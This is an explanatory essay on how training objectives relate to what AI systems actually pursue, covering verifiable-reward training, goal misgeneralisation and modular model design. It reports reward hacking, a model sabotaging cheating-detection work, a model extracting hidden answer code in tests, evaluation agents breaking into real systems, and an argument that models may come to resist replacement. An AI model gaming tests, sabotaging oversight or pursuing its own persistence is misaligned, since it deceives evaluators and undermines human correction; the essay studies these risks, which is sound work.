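Saying that a coding model "has the goal" of writing good software could mean four different things. The first is the designers' intention, which here is software that works. The second is the written objective, the quantity that training raises, such as the share of automated tests that a program passes. The third is the rewarded behaviour, which is everything that raises this quantity, including writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. The fourth is the aim the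 system pursues, meaning the one that best explains its choices, especially in situations that training did not cover.

| Sense of "goal" | A coding model | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | Software that works | None, since nobody designed them |
| Written objective | Share of tests passed | None; fitness only describes which genes spread |
| Rewarded behaviour | Anything that passes the tests | Anything that left more descendants |
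| What the system pursues | Working software, passed tests, or something else that went with them in training | Food, love, status and much else |

If the written objective differs from the intended one, a system can go wrong even though its training worked perfectly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that looked right during training but turns out to be wrong afterwards. Misgeneralisation can happen even when the engineers reward exactly the right thing.

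Engineers cannot tell what a system pursues by reading the objective it was trained on. The training program computes the reward and uses it to adjust the weights, but the finished network need not contain the objective in any form.

### Games and proteins

Board games provide good early examples of a chosen objective. *AlphaZero*, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started with the rules of a game and no human games to study. By playing against itself, it trained a neural network to estimate which moves were promising and who was likely to win. It then used those estimates to search possible continuations and choose its moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the same method reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go.

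Two features of board games made this possible. The rules define winning, so the training objective is exactly what the designers intend. Self-play also gives useful feedback from the first day, since one of two terrible players will usually beat the other. The result was narrow, though, because only the training method carried over between games. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

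AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that made it famous. Predicting protein shapes never helped an animal leave more offspring, so natural selection could not favour it. Engineers could train a system to do it because biologists had spent decades measuring protein shapes in the laboratory. *Structural biology*, a review of the field, reports that the training data included more than 170,000 structures and that the public database holds about 200 million predictions.

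AlphaZero and AlphaFold show that a chosen objective can make a machine better than people at one task. A general intelligence needs many skills, including some that nobody thought to reward. Developers usually start with a language model, which has already learned a little of nearly everything from text, and then reward it for correct answers.

### How training on checkable answers works

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the method in unusual detail. Its simplest model, R1-Zero, began as a language model that had only gone through pretraining. Training then repeated the following steps:

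1. Take a question with a known answer, or a programming task with tests.
2. Have the model write 16 attempts, each with its reasoning first and a final answer in a fixed format.
3. Let a program compare each final answer with the key, or compile the code and run the tests. A correct attempt earns a reward and an incorrect one does not. Following the format earns a separate reward.
4. Compare each attempt's reward *r* with those of the other 15, which gives its advantage *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.
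5. Adjust the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far the model can move at once.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 get the same format reward, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Nobody grades the reasoning, so the model can reach the answer by any method.

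R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high school math students, its average single-try accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 86.7%. Its responses also grew longer during training and included more checking of earlier steps, which nobody had explicitly taught it to do.

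This kind of training favours mathematics and code because a program can check them consistently and with little computation. No such program exists for a good essay or sound advice. For those, DeepSeek trained another network on 66,000 pairs of responses to predict which one a language model would prefer, and rewarded R1 for responses that this network scored highly. The company used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which the model scores well in ways that defeat the purpose of the score. For the same reason, it did not use trained networks to score reasoning tasks.

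Even with an exact checker, engineers get only what they reward. DeepSeek's R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it hard to read but did not make its answers wrong. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, and accuracy fell slightly. People evolved to be intelligible to one another because those who were not did worse, but engineers have to think of that requirement themselves.

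### New ability, or better use of old ability

Rewards may teach a model little that is new. Each attempt yields at most one bit about whether the answer was right, so the rewards in R1-Zero's whole run supplied at most 5.3 million bits. By the earlier estimate, a batch of a million tokens of text can supply 3.3 million bits, so two batches of pretraining could carry more information than all of those rewards.

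The method also stops working on problems that are much too hard. If all 16 attempts fail, they all get the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them over the others. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has only a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this doubt by giving models many tries at each problem, before and after training with checkable rewards. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* each time, its chance of doing so within *k* tries is

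1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose that a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any one try, and that training turns it into a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Its score in a single try rises from 5% to 50%. But the base model overtakes the trained one when both get 14 tries at each problem, and it solves almost all of the problems with 128 tries.

Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their trained versions on six mathematics benchmarks, as well as on programming and problems with images. The trained models did better when given one try, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. In a separate run, training raised single-try success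 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but success within 256 tries fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions did better than its base at every number of tries.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@*k* gives credit for lucky answers. On the AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as correct only if another language model judged its reasoning to be sound as well. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base at every number of tries up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025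 competitions. The 2025 problems came out after the base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised them.

They also explain how a reward for answers can improve reasoning that nobody checks. Let *p* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and suppose that sound reasoning gives the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with probability β. The average sound attempt then earns

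(1 − *p*)(α − β)

more than the average attempt. So long as α is larger than β, training makes sound reasoning more common. If some trick gives the right answer more reliably than honest work does, the sign flips and training reinforces the trick.

The reply weakens the original claim but doesn't refute it. Wen and colleagues found little difference on easier benchmarks and no improvement on Minerva, and their judge can make mistakes. Lucky guesses also can't explain the programming results, since a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard problems from one benchmark, and found at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of the problems.

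Much of the disagreement seems to come from testing on different kinds of problem. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with two to ten steps, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Training with rewards made the models more reliable on problems of that length but did not raise the share they could solve within 128 tries. Training with rewards on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised that share on harder problems by up to 42%. They call this range the edge of competence. Models could not learn a new type of story problem from rewards if they had seen none in pretraining, but they could if such problems made up 1% of the pretraining data.

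Rewards can also lead a model to find steps it was never shown. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), a model learned single moves in a symbol-rewriting game and was then rewarded for reaching the right final symbol. The harder problems were too long to solve one move at a time within the model's token limit. Before the rewards, it solved none of the 32 hardest in 1,024 tries each. Afterwards it reliably solved such problems within 16 tries, using valid shortcuts. For instance, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model could learn to turn "bae" straight into "a". However, models may first need to see some steps combined. In *Select and Improve* (2026), rewards did not teach models to chain skills that they had only seen separately.

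For publicly released models, most of the gain from outcome-based reinforcement learning so far seems to be in reliability. The preprint *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with their base models on physics and mathematics. Where the base model had enough tokens to finish, training mainly made its answers right more often. Problems that the trained model solved and the base model got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting those that only the base model solved. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and all of them had already learned to reason at length before this training. A result for agents, which act over many steps, suggests otherwise. *KARL* (2026) reports an agent that did better in two tries after training than its base model did in sixteen.

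These studies suggest that rewards can build new procedures, mostly from pieces learned in pretraining. Greater reliability is still very useful. Raising a system's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing a 20-step job from 12% to 82%. The largest companies also train on more problems and for longer than most academic researchers can, so their models may have gained more new ability than these results suggest.

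### What happens when the objective is only a proxy

An answer key is an unusually good proxy. For most of what people want from a general intelligence, the available score is equal to the true value plus some error. If the two are independent, normally distributed and average zero, the expected true value of something with a given score is

score × var(true) / (var(true) + var(error))

where "var" is the variance, a measure of spread. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, half of any high score is illusory. Suppose that both have a variance of 1 and an engineer picks the best-scoring of a thousand candidates. The winner's score will be about 4.6 on average and its true value about 2.3. Had the engineer been able to see true values, the best candidate would have been worth about 3.2.

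This is a mild failure, because selecting for higher scores still improves the result. The failure can be much worse when the errors are not normally distributed. If one candidate in a thousand exploits a bug that gives it the top score regardless of quality, an engineer who picks the best of ten will get such a candidate about 1% of the time. With ten thousand candidates, the engineer will almost certainly get one, and on average it will be no better than a candidate picked at random. Reinforcement learning can compare millions of attempts, so it is good at finding rare bugs.

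In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of how learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks that they knew to be vulnerable. It learned to cheat, as they expected, and at about the same time began to misbehave in unrelated tests. When they asked it to work on software for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. The study shows that a flaw in one objective can affect much more than the task it was written for, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens by accident, because the researchers had made cheating easy to discover.

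Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. The AI testing organisation METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

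| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and says the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. It also does not think less visible cheating would necessarily be good news, since future models might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

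Such behaviour can affect more than test scores. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Even if the reward has no bugs, the system may still learn to pursue something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs through an obstacle-filled level to reach a coin. The agent got a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

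The agent still avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it had apparently learned to go right instead of to get the coin. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this from incompetence because a better planner makes fewer mistakes but pursues a wrong goal more effectively. Some coins lie on the way to the end, so an agent that ignores them still collects many. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, a standard agent got 59.13% of the coins, compared with an estimated 55.50% for one that ignored them.

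When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

The right goal is not always so clear. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went for the gem. Its training had not settled whether the colour or the shape mattered. The engineers knew which they meant, but they would have had to anticipate the difference and include examples of it in training.

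### Whether humans' departure from fitness is a warning

Langosco and colleagues compare their agents with people, who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. Others go further and argue that training an AI on an objective will probably not produce an AI that pursues it. They reason that selection for fitness is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and that it produced a species that uses contraception.

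Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected to this argument in essays on the forum LessWrong in 2023. He pointed out that natural selection shaped genes rather than individual synapses. Those genes set up the brain's reward circuits and ways of learning, and people then acquired their values by learning within their own lifetimes. Gradient descent, by contrast, uses the training objective to adjust a network's weights directly at every step.

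Pope also denied that modern people are like a system that trained in one environment and then moved to another. People who like ice cream grew up with it, ate it and found it rewarding, so they learned their values in the modern environment rather than on the savannah. In his view, this shows that a learner comes to want what its rewards reinforce, so engineers should be careful about what they reward. He saw no evidence in it that a system will suddenly abandon the goals it learned in training.

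The best reply relies on CoinRun rather than evolution. In CoinRun, gradient descent adjusted one network directly, using a correct reward, and the agent still learned the wrong goal. None of the differences Pope lists apply there. His account still fits the result, because moving right had earned every reward in training, and choosing better levels largely fixed the problem.

Pope seems right that the human case is weak evidence about how often trained systems will depart from their objectives, because it is a single example from a very different process. Human ancestors had no concept of fitness, so they could hardly have pursued it, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want. But the experiments show that such departures can happen, and engineers can only correct the ones they think to test for.

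### Whether a mind needs evolved drives

In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks that the different pressures that shaped animals and language models matter more than their differences in hardware or learning algorithms. Animals evolved to keep their bodies alive in a dangerous world, which gave them fear, curiosity, play and a strong interest in other animals' intentions. Language models learn first to imitate text, then to earn rewards on tasks, and then to please users, whose reactions help companies decide which version to release. Karpathy calls this "commercial evolution" and argues that it produces less general minds, because an animal faces many kinds of challenge and dies if it fails at any of them, while a model doesn't die if it fails at a task such as counting the letters in a word.

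Karpathy's argument overstates the contrast between evolved and designed minds, though it could still mean that designed minds lack something they need. Animals survive many failures, and evolved minds are uneven too. Selection left people poor at arithmetic that any calculator can do. Engineers can also reward breadth by training a model on thousands of kinds of task and adding more where it does badly, but they need a way to score each one. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect models to be strongest on tasks for which someone has written a checker, and a weaker reason to think that they can't become general.

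Some drives probably help with learning. An animal that could learn only from its number of grandchildren would get feedback far too late to use it, whereas hunger and curiosity give it feedback within minutes. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work showing that agents with limited experience often do better on the true objective when they train on a proxy for it. Engineers can add proxies where they help, such as small rewards for exploring, and leave out drives such as boredom where they don't. The proxies they add carry the same kinds of risk as evolved drives.

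Menezes (2016) argues in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* that any designed system much more intelligent than people will end up inert. His example is a sliding-block puzzle in which a solution is worth 100 points minus the number of moves. In the case he considers, the best possible score is 98, after two moves. If the system can also rewrite its own scoring rule, it can set the score to infinity and leave the puzzle unsolved. Engineers could try to protect the rule, but a system more intelligent than they are would by definition find a way past any protection they could devise. Evolved minds avoid this because those that stop trying to survive die out.

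Menezes argues that protecting a designed system's scoring rule can even be harmful, because a system that finds the rule hard to change has more time to start an evolutionary process of its own, which would produce minds with a drive to persist. He allows that the whole argument might fail if maximising a score cannot explain something about conscious beings.

Menezes's argument assumes that the system judges the change by its new rule. A system that used its current rule would see that rewriting the rule leaves the puzzle unsolved, which is worth less than nothing, and would solve the puzzle for 98 points instead. Similarly, someone who wants their children to be safe would not take a pill that only made them believe the children were safe. Whether a system is vulnerable therefore depends on whether it pursues the outcome or the score, and the written objective does not determine which.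 Reward hacking shows that present models sometimes pursue the score, so the danger that Sotala called wireheading is real for some designs, but Menezes does not show that it is inevitable.

Commercial pressure also works against inertness. Developers would not release a model that stopped doing its tasks, and would go back to an earlier version. This protection fails once a system can prevent its own replacement, which is the kind of system Menezes has in mind. Even before then, if choosing between versions of a model counts as a form of evolution, his own argument implies that models will come to put their own persistence first.

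## Building a mind from separable parts

Gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network, so training a model to write better code can make it worse at something else. By contrast, a mechanic can fit a new gearbox in a car without changing the brakes. If engineers could build minds from similarly separable parts, they could improve, replace and reuse one ability at a time. Sotala and Bostrom both counted new mental modules among the advantages of digital minds. But evolution may produce modules too, and networks that learn may not divide into separate parts as cleanly as cars do.

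### What counts as a module

A module is a part that does a distinct job and whose elements interact much more with one another than with other parts. A part can meet one of these conditions without the other. A structural module is a group of neurons with many connections to one another and few to the rest of the network, whatever the group does. A functional module does a distinct job, such as recognising faces, but its neurons may be scattered across the network.

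In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon illustrated the structural condition with a building. Its outer walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, while the rooms take days to match one another. For the first few hours, an observer can predict what happens in one room without knowing about the others. After that, the observer needs only one thermometer per room. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable.

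Researchers often measure structural modularity by dividing a network into groups and calculating

*Q* = share of connections within groups − share expected by chance

for the division that makes *Q* largest. With two groups of equal size, chance alone would put about half of the connections within groups. If 90% are there, *Q* is 0.4. A high *Q* does not show that either group has a job of its own.

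### Simon's watchmakers

Simon's best-known argument for modules concerns two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Each time a watchmaker adds a part, there is a 1% chance that a customer will telephone. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so when he answers a call he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

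Let *p* be the chance of a call at each step and *S*ₖ the average number of steps it takes to put *k* parts together. Adding the last part takes 1/(1 − *p*) tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker has to put together the other *k* − 1 parts. So

*S*ₖ = (1 + *S*ₖ₋₁) / (1 − *p*)

and since no parts take no steps, this works out to

*S*ₖ = ((1 − *p*)^−*k* − 1) / *p*

Tempus needs *S*₁₀₀₀, or about 2,316,000 steps, for each watch. Hora needs *S*₁₀, or about 10.6 steps, for each assembly of ten. Each watch takes 111 assemblies (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), so he needs about 1,174 steps per watch. Tempus therefore takes almost 2,000 times as long.

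Simon's figure was 4,000. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper, gives the derivation above, which he credits to Tom Leighton, and explains Simon's mistake. Simon multiplied the number of attempts by the work lost in each interrupted one, about 100 steps for Tempus and 5 for Hora. But nine out of ten of Hora's attempts are not interrupted, and each of those takes the full ten steps. Simon's method therefore counts only about half of Hora's work.

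The advantage also depends heavily on how often the telephone rings. If the chance of a call is 0.1% instead of 1%, Tempus takes only about 1.5 times as long as Hora. If nobody calls, Tempus finishes first, because he needs 1,000 steps and Hora needs 1,110. Subassemblies save time only when the work keeps getting interrupted.

Simon's other example is a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. Here the saving comes from testing each dial separately, so dividing a problem into parts helps a learner much less if it only finds out whether the whole solution worked, as when its reward depends on the final answer alone.

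### Evolution makes modules too

Simon meant the watchmakers to explain why so many complex systems in nature consist of parts within parts. He concluded that these are the systems that have had time to evolve. If he is right, modularity is not unique to engineered systems.

His argument does not explain why selection would favor a modular brain over a tangled one that works equally well. A modular brain may be easier to change later, but selection does not act on future benefits. Researchers have used simulated evolution to look for a more immediate reason.

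In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small networks under goals that kept changing but always shared the same subproblems. These networks became modular and adapted quickly to each new goal, whereas networks evolved under a fixed goal became tangled and adapted slowly. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically and reported that such changing goals can dramatically speed up evolution.

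It is unclear how many natural environments change in this way, or do so often enough to matter. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) therefore tested an explanation that works in a constant environment. Connections between neurons take material to build and energy to run, so selection should favour brains with fewer and shorter ones. The simulated networks received input from eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and their task was to detect whether there was an "object" on both sides. Selection rewarded only correct answers in one set of runs, while in another it also favoured less wiring about a quarter of the time.

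After 25,000 generations, the median *Q* was 0.18 without the wiring cost and 0.42 with it. The median network with the cost also did the task perfectly, compared with 98% correct for the median network without it. When Clune and colleagues changed the question to whether there was an object on either side, networks that had evolved with the cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, while the others took 65.

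They also checked whether the structural modules had separate jobs. In 56% of the runs with a wiring penalty, the left and right pixels fed into different modules, and in 39% the network had one neuron that perfectly answered the question for the left side and another that did so for the right. Neither ever happened without the penalty. But the penalty also raised *Q* on a task that needed all eight pixels at once and could not be divided, so penalizing wiring can produce structural modules even when there are no separate jobs.

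Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) that penalizing wiring also leads to modules made of smaller modules, much like Hora's watches. The networks in these experiments are tiny, so they provide little evidence about how real brains evolved. But they show that selection can produce modules without foresight, because tangled wiring lowers fitness.

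Evolved systems may be easier to modify than engineered ones. Abbott, in *Complex Systems + Systems Engineering = Complex Systems Engineering*, argues that engineers usually optimise a system for particular properties and give little thought to how it will change later. Each evolved system, by contrast, is a modification of an earlier one, and lineages whose structure made modification difficult have tended to be outcompeted. He also points to parts that serve many purposes. An engineer who insisted on one part per job would not have designed the hand, which can type, sew, feel the temperature of a bath and throw a punch.

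### How modular the brain is

Neuroscientists disagree about how many parts the brain has. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Salatiello (2026), reports that estimates of the number of areas in the cortex generally range from 100 to 200, though one popular recent map has 180 in each hemisphere. Researchers who group together regions that are active at the same time find between 7 and 20 large networks.

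Researchers disagree more deeply about where these parts get their functions. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) says the mind is a collection of specialised programs that evolved to solve particular problems, such as judging how objects move or reading emotional expressions. His "iron law" is that a program that makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes that mind stupid about others. He concludes that no master algorithm for general intelligence is possible.

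The forum essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* takes nearly the opposite view, that genes supply the learning machinery, the reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and experience supplies the rest. Its most striking evidence is an experiment from 2000 in which researchers rewired ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That part developed the edge-detecting features of visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see, though not quite as well as with normal visual cortex. Blind people who navigate by the echoes of their own clicks also seem to process those echoes mainly in areas that sighted people use for vision.

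The same areas turn up in the same places in every brain, but according to the essay, this could happen without innate modules. Genes could determine the layout while experience determines most of what each part does. If the eyes always connect to the same region, for example, that region will always learn to see. An adult brain would have functional modules whether they were innate or learned.

Language models are some evidence against Tooby's stronger claim, since one architecture and one training method have produced systems that translate, write programs and solve mathematics problems. He is more convincing when he argues that a collection of specialists needs a way to choose which of them to use for each task, and a shared format for exchanging information. Designers of modular AI have had to solve both problems.

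### What only an engineer can do with a part

Evolution can build a module, and by duplicating genes it can make a spare copy that later takes on a new function. But it cannot transplant a working organ from one branch of the animal kingdom to another. People have a blind spot in each eye, where nerve fibres pass through the retina on their way to the brain. Octopuses have no blind spot, because their fibres run behind the retina, but no vertebrate can inherit an octopus eye. No one can copy a trained part of one person's brain into another's either, so people have to teach each other, which takes years and transfers only some of what the teacher knows.

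Engineers can copy a trained part exactly, replace it with a better one, or move it into another system. Salatiello lists such operations among the main reasons modular designs succeed in engineering. These operations are an advantage over evolution, but a transplanted part is useful only if it works with the rest of its new system. Present AI systems have several kinds of replaceable part, which differ considerably in how well they work after being moved.

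### Mixtures of experts

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has an attention stage, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces that feed-forward network with several, called experts, and adds a small router that chooses a few of them for each token. If **x** is the list of numbers that represents a token, the layer's output is

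**y** = Σ softmax(*r*(**x**))ᵢ · *M*ᵢ(**x**)

where *M*ᵢ is expert *i*, *r*(**x**) = **Wx** is the router's list of scores, and the sum covers only the *k* experts with the highest scores. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Suppose that four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and that *k* is 2. The weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the layer runs only the first two experts and adds 0.64 times the output of one to 0.24 times the output of the other. (Some systems rescale these two weights so that they add up to one.)

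The main benefit of a mixture of experts is that a model can have many more parameters than it uses for any one token. Salatiello reports that an early version from 2017 increased the capacity of language models a thousandfold with a modest rise in computation. The Switch Transformer, which sends each token to a single expert, sped up training sevenfold. Several leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, now use mixtures of experts.

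The word "experts" can be misleading. When engineers train all the experts together, nothing requires one to learn chemistry and another French. Salatiello cites experiments in which modular networks trained without information about how the task divided into subtasks often failed to specialise and showed no consistent improvement. The experts are built as structural modules, but engineers have to check whether they are also functional ones. An engineer who wants to replace a model's knowledge of chemistry may find no single expert that contains it.

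### Low-rank adapters

An adapter is a small trained addition to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The most common type is the low-rank adapter. Suppose that one of the model's weight matrices, **W**, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Instead of changing them, engineers train a tall matrix **B** of 4,096 by 8 and a wide matrix **A** of 8 by 4,096, and the layer computes

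**Wx** + **B**(**Ax**)

The two new matrices together have 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as **W**. The 8 is the adapter's rank, which limits what the adapter can do because **A** reduces the input to eight numbers and **B** can change the output in only eight independent directions.

This is often enough to adjust a skill the model mostly has already. When Edward Hu and colleagues introduced the method in 2021, they reported that it could cut the number of trained parameters in GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, by a factor of 10,000. It performed about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the tasks they tried. A company can therefore keep one large model and hundreds of small adapters, and switch adapters for different customers.

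Engineers can sometimes combine adapters too. Salatiello describes how researchers used an earlier kind of adapter, putting one for a task and another for a language into the same model so that it could do the task in that language. But an adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights, so engineers should not expect it to do anything useful in a model with different weights.

### Experts that different groups train separately

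A mixture of experts would be more like a car if separate teams could build the experts and join them later. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, developed a way to do this for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without sharing their data. It works in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on public text. Theirs had 7 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens.
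2. Give each organisation a copy. The organisation adds a second expert beside the original feed-forward network in every layer, freezes everything else, and trains the new expert on its own data.
3. Have each organisation also train its own row of the router matrix, starting from an average representation of its documents.
4. Collect the experts and their rows into one model. Some further training of the router on public data is optional.

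Because every new expert is trained alongside the same frozen public model, experts trained separately can work together. Adding separate experts for mathematics, code and educational text to the public model raised the average score over 24 tasks from 36.9 to 47.8. A version whose experts were not trained alongside the public model scored only 38.8. It scored 19.3 in mathematics, compared with about 50 for the full method, even though it included a mathematics expert.

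Shi and colleagues report an average improvement of 41% over the public model, but that is hard to reconcile with their tables, where the averages rise by 30% with four data sets and 24% with eight. Much of the gain also comes from subjects that the public model's training data barely covered. The mathematics score rose from 8.1 to 50.7, but any sensible way of adding mathematical text would have raised it. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose only from 57.0 to 59.9.

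A fairer test of modular construction is to compare it with a mixture of experts trained on all the data together. That model scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation, enough to cover half the data, and 51.5 with twice the computation, enough to cover all of it. Separate training therefore did slightly better than joint training for the same computation and somewhat worse for the same data. This is a good result for a method designed mainly to keep data private, but it does not suggest that separate parts make a more capable mind.

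The recipe failed when some of the same researchers applied it to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and to reason. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found that an expert cannot learn these behaviours well while the attention layers around it stay frozen. They let each expert's training change the shared layers as well, in stages, then averaged the different versions of those layers and trained a new router on 5% of the instruction data. They added the experts one at a time to a 7-billion-parameter model:

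| Experts added so far | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Mathematics | 38.9 | 43.4 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
| Mathematics, code | 42.3 | 38.5 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| Mathematics, code, tool use | 46.5 | 40.6 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| All four | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
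| Retraining on everything instead | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |

Each new expert greatly improved its own subject and hardly affected the existing experts' skills. But the separation isn't perfect. Safety scores rose 18 points when the mathematics expert was added, probably because every expert also trained on some general instruction data. Chat scores fell ten points over the whole process, and no single expert caused the drop. Retraining the whole model produced much better code.

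Separate experts reduce the training needed to add new subjects, which is useful to anyone who updates a model often. A developer who adds ten subjects one after another, and retrains on everything each time, has to process 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55 subjects' worth of data. Training a separate expert for each subject takes 10 subjects' worth, plus a little work on the router.

Networks that have diverged during training do not combine well by default. When Morrison and colleagues trained ordinary models separately on the four subjects, including a long stage of further pretraining, and averaged their weights, the resulting model scored 6.5 overall, far below the 31.3 of the model they started from. Experts avoid this problem only by being trained around the same base model, so developers who replace the base model have to retrain all of its experts.

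### Tools

Tools are the easiest parts of current AI systems to replace. A language model that needs to multiply two long numbers can write a request in a fixed format, and the software around it passes the request to a calculator and adds the answer to the model's text. Search engines, databases and programs that run code work the same way.

A calculator helps a model with tasks that involve many small steps, because it does every step exactly, while the model's occasional mistakes add up. Stored information can help as much as calculation. In 2022, DeepMind researchers reported that a model able to look up passages in a database of two trillion tokens predicted text about as well as models with 25 times as many parameters.

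A model has to learn when and how to call a tool. In Morrison and colleagues' experiment, training a tool-use expert raised the score on a test of correct function calls from 25.3 to 46.4. Once a model has this skill, developers can replace a calculator without retraining the model, or replace the model and keep the calculator, because the two exchange only text. This advantage over evolved minds is modest, since people use calculators too. Exchanging only text also limits how closely a tool can work with the model, so a calculator can return an answer but cannot give the model a better sense of number.

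### Superposition

Engineers add experts, adapters and tools as separate parts, but the abilities a network learns seldom have such clear boundaries. One reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

Two neurons can store three features, for example, if each feature is a direction in the plane of their activities and the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

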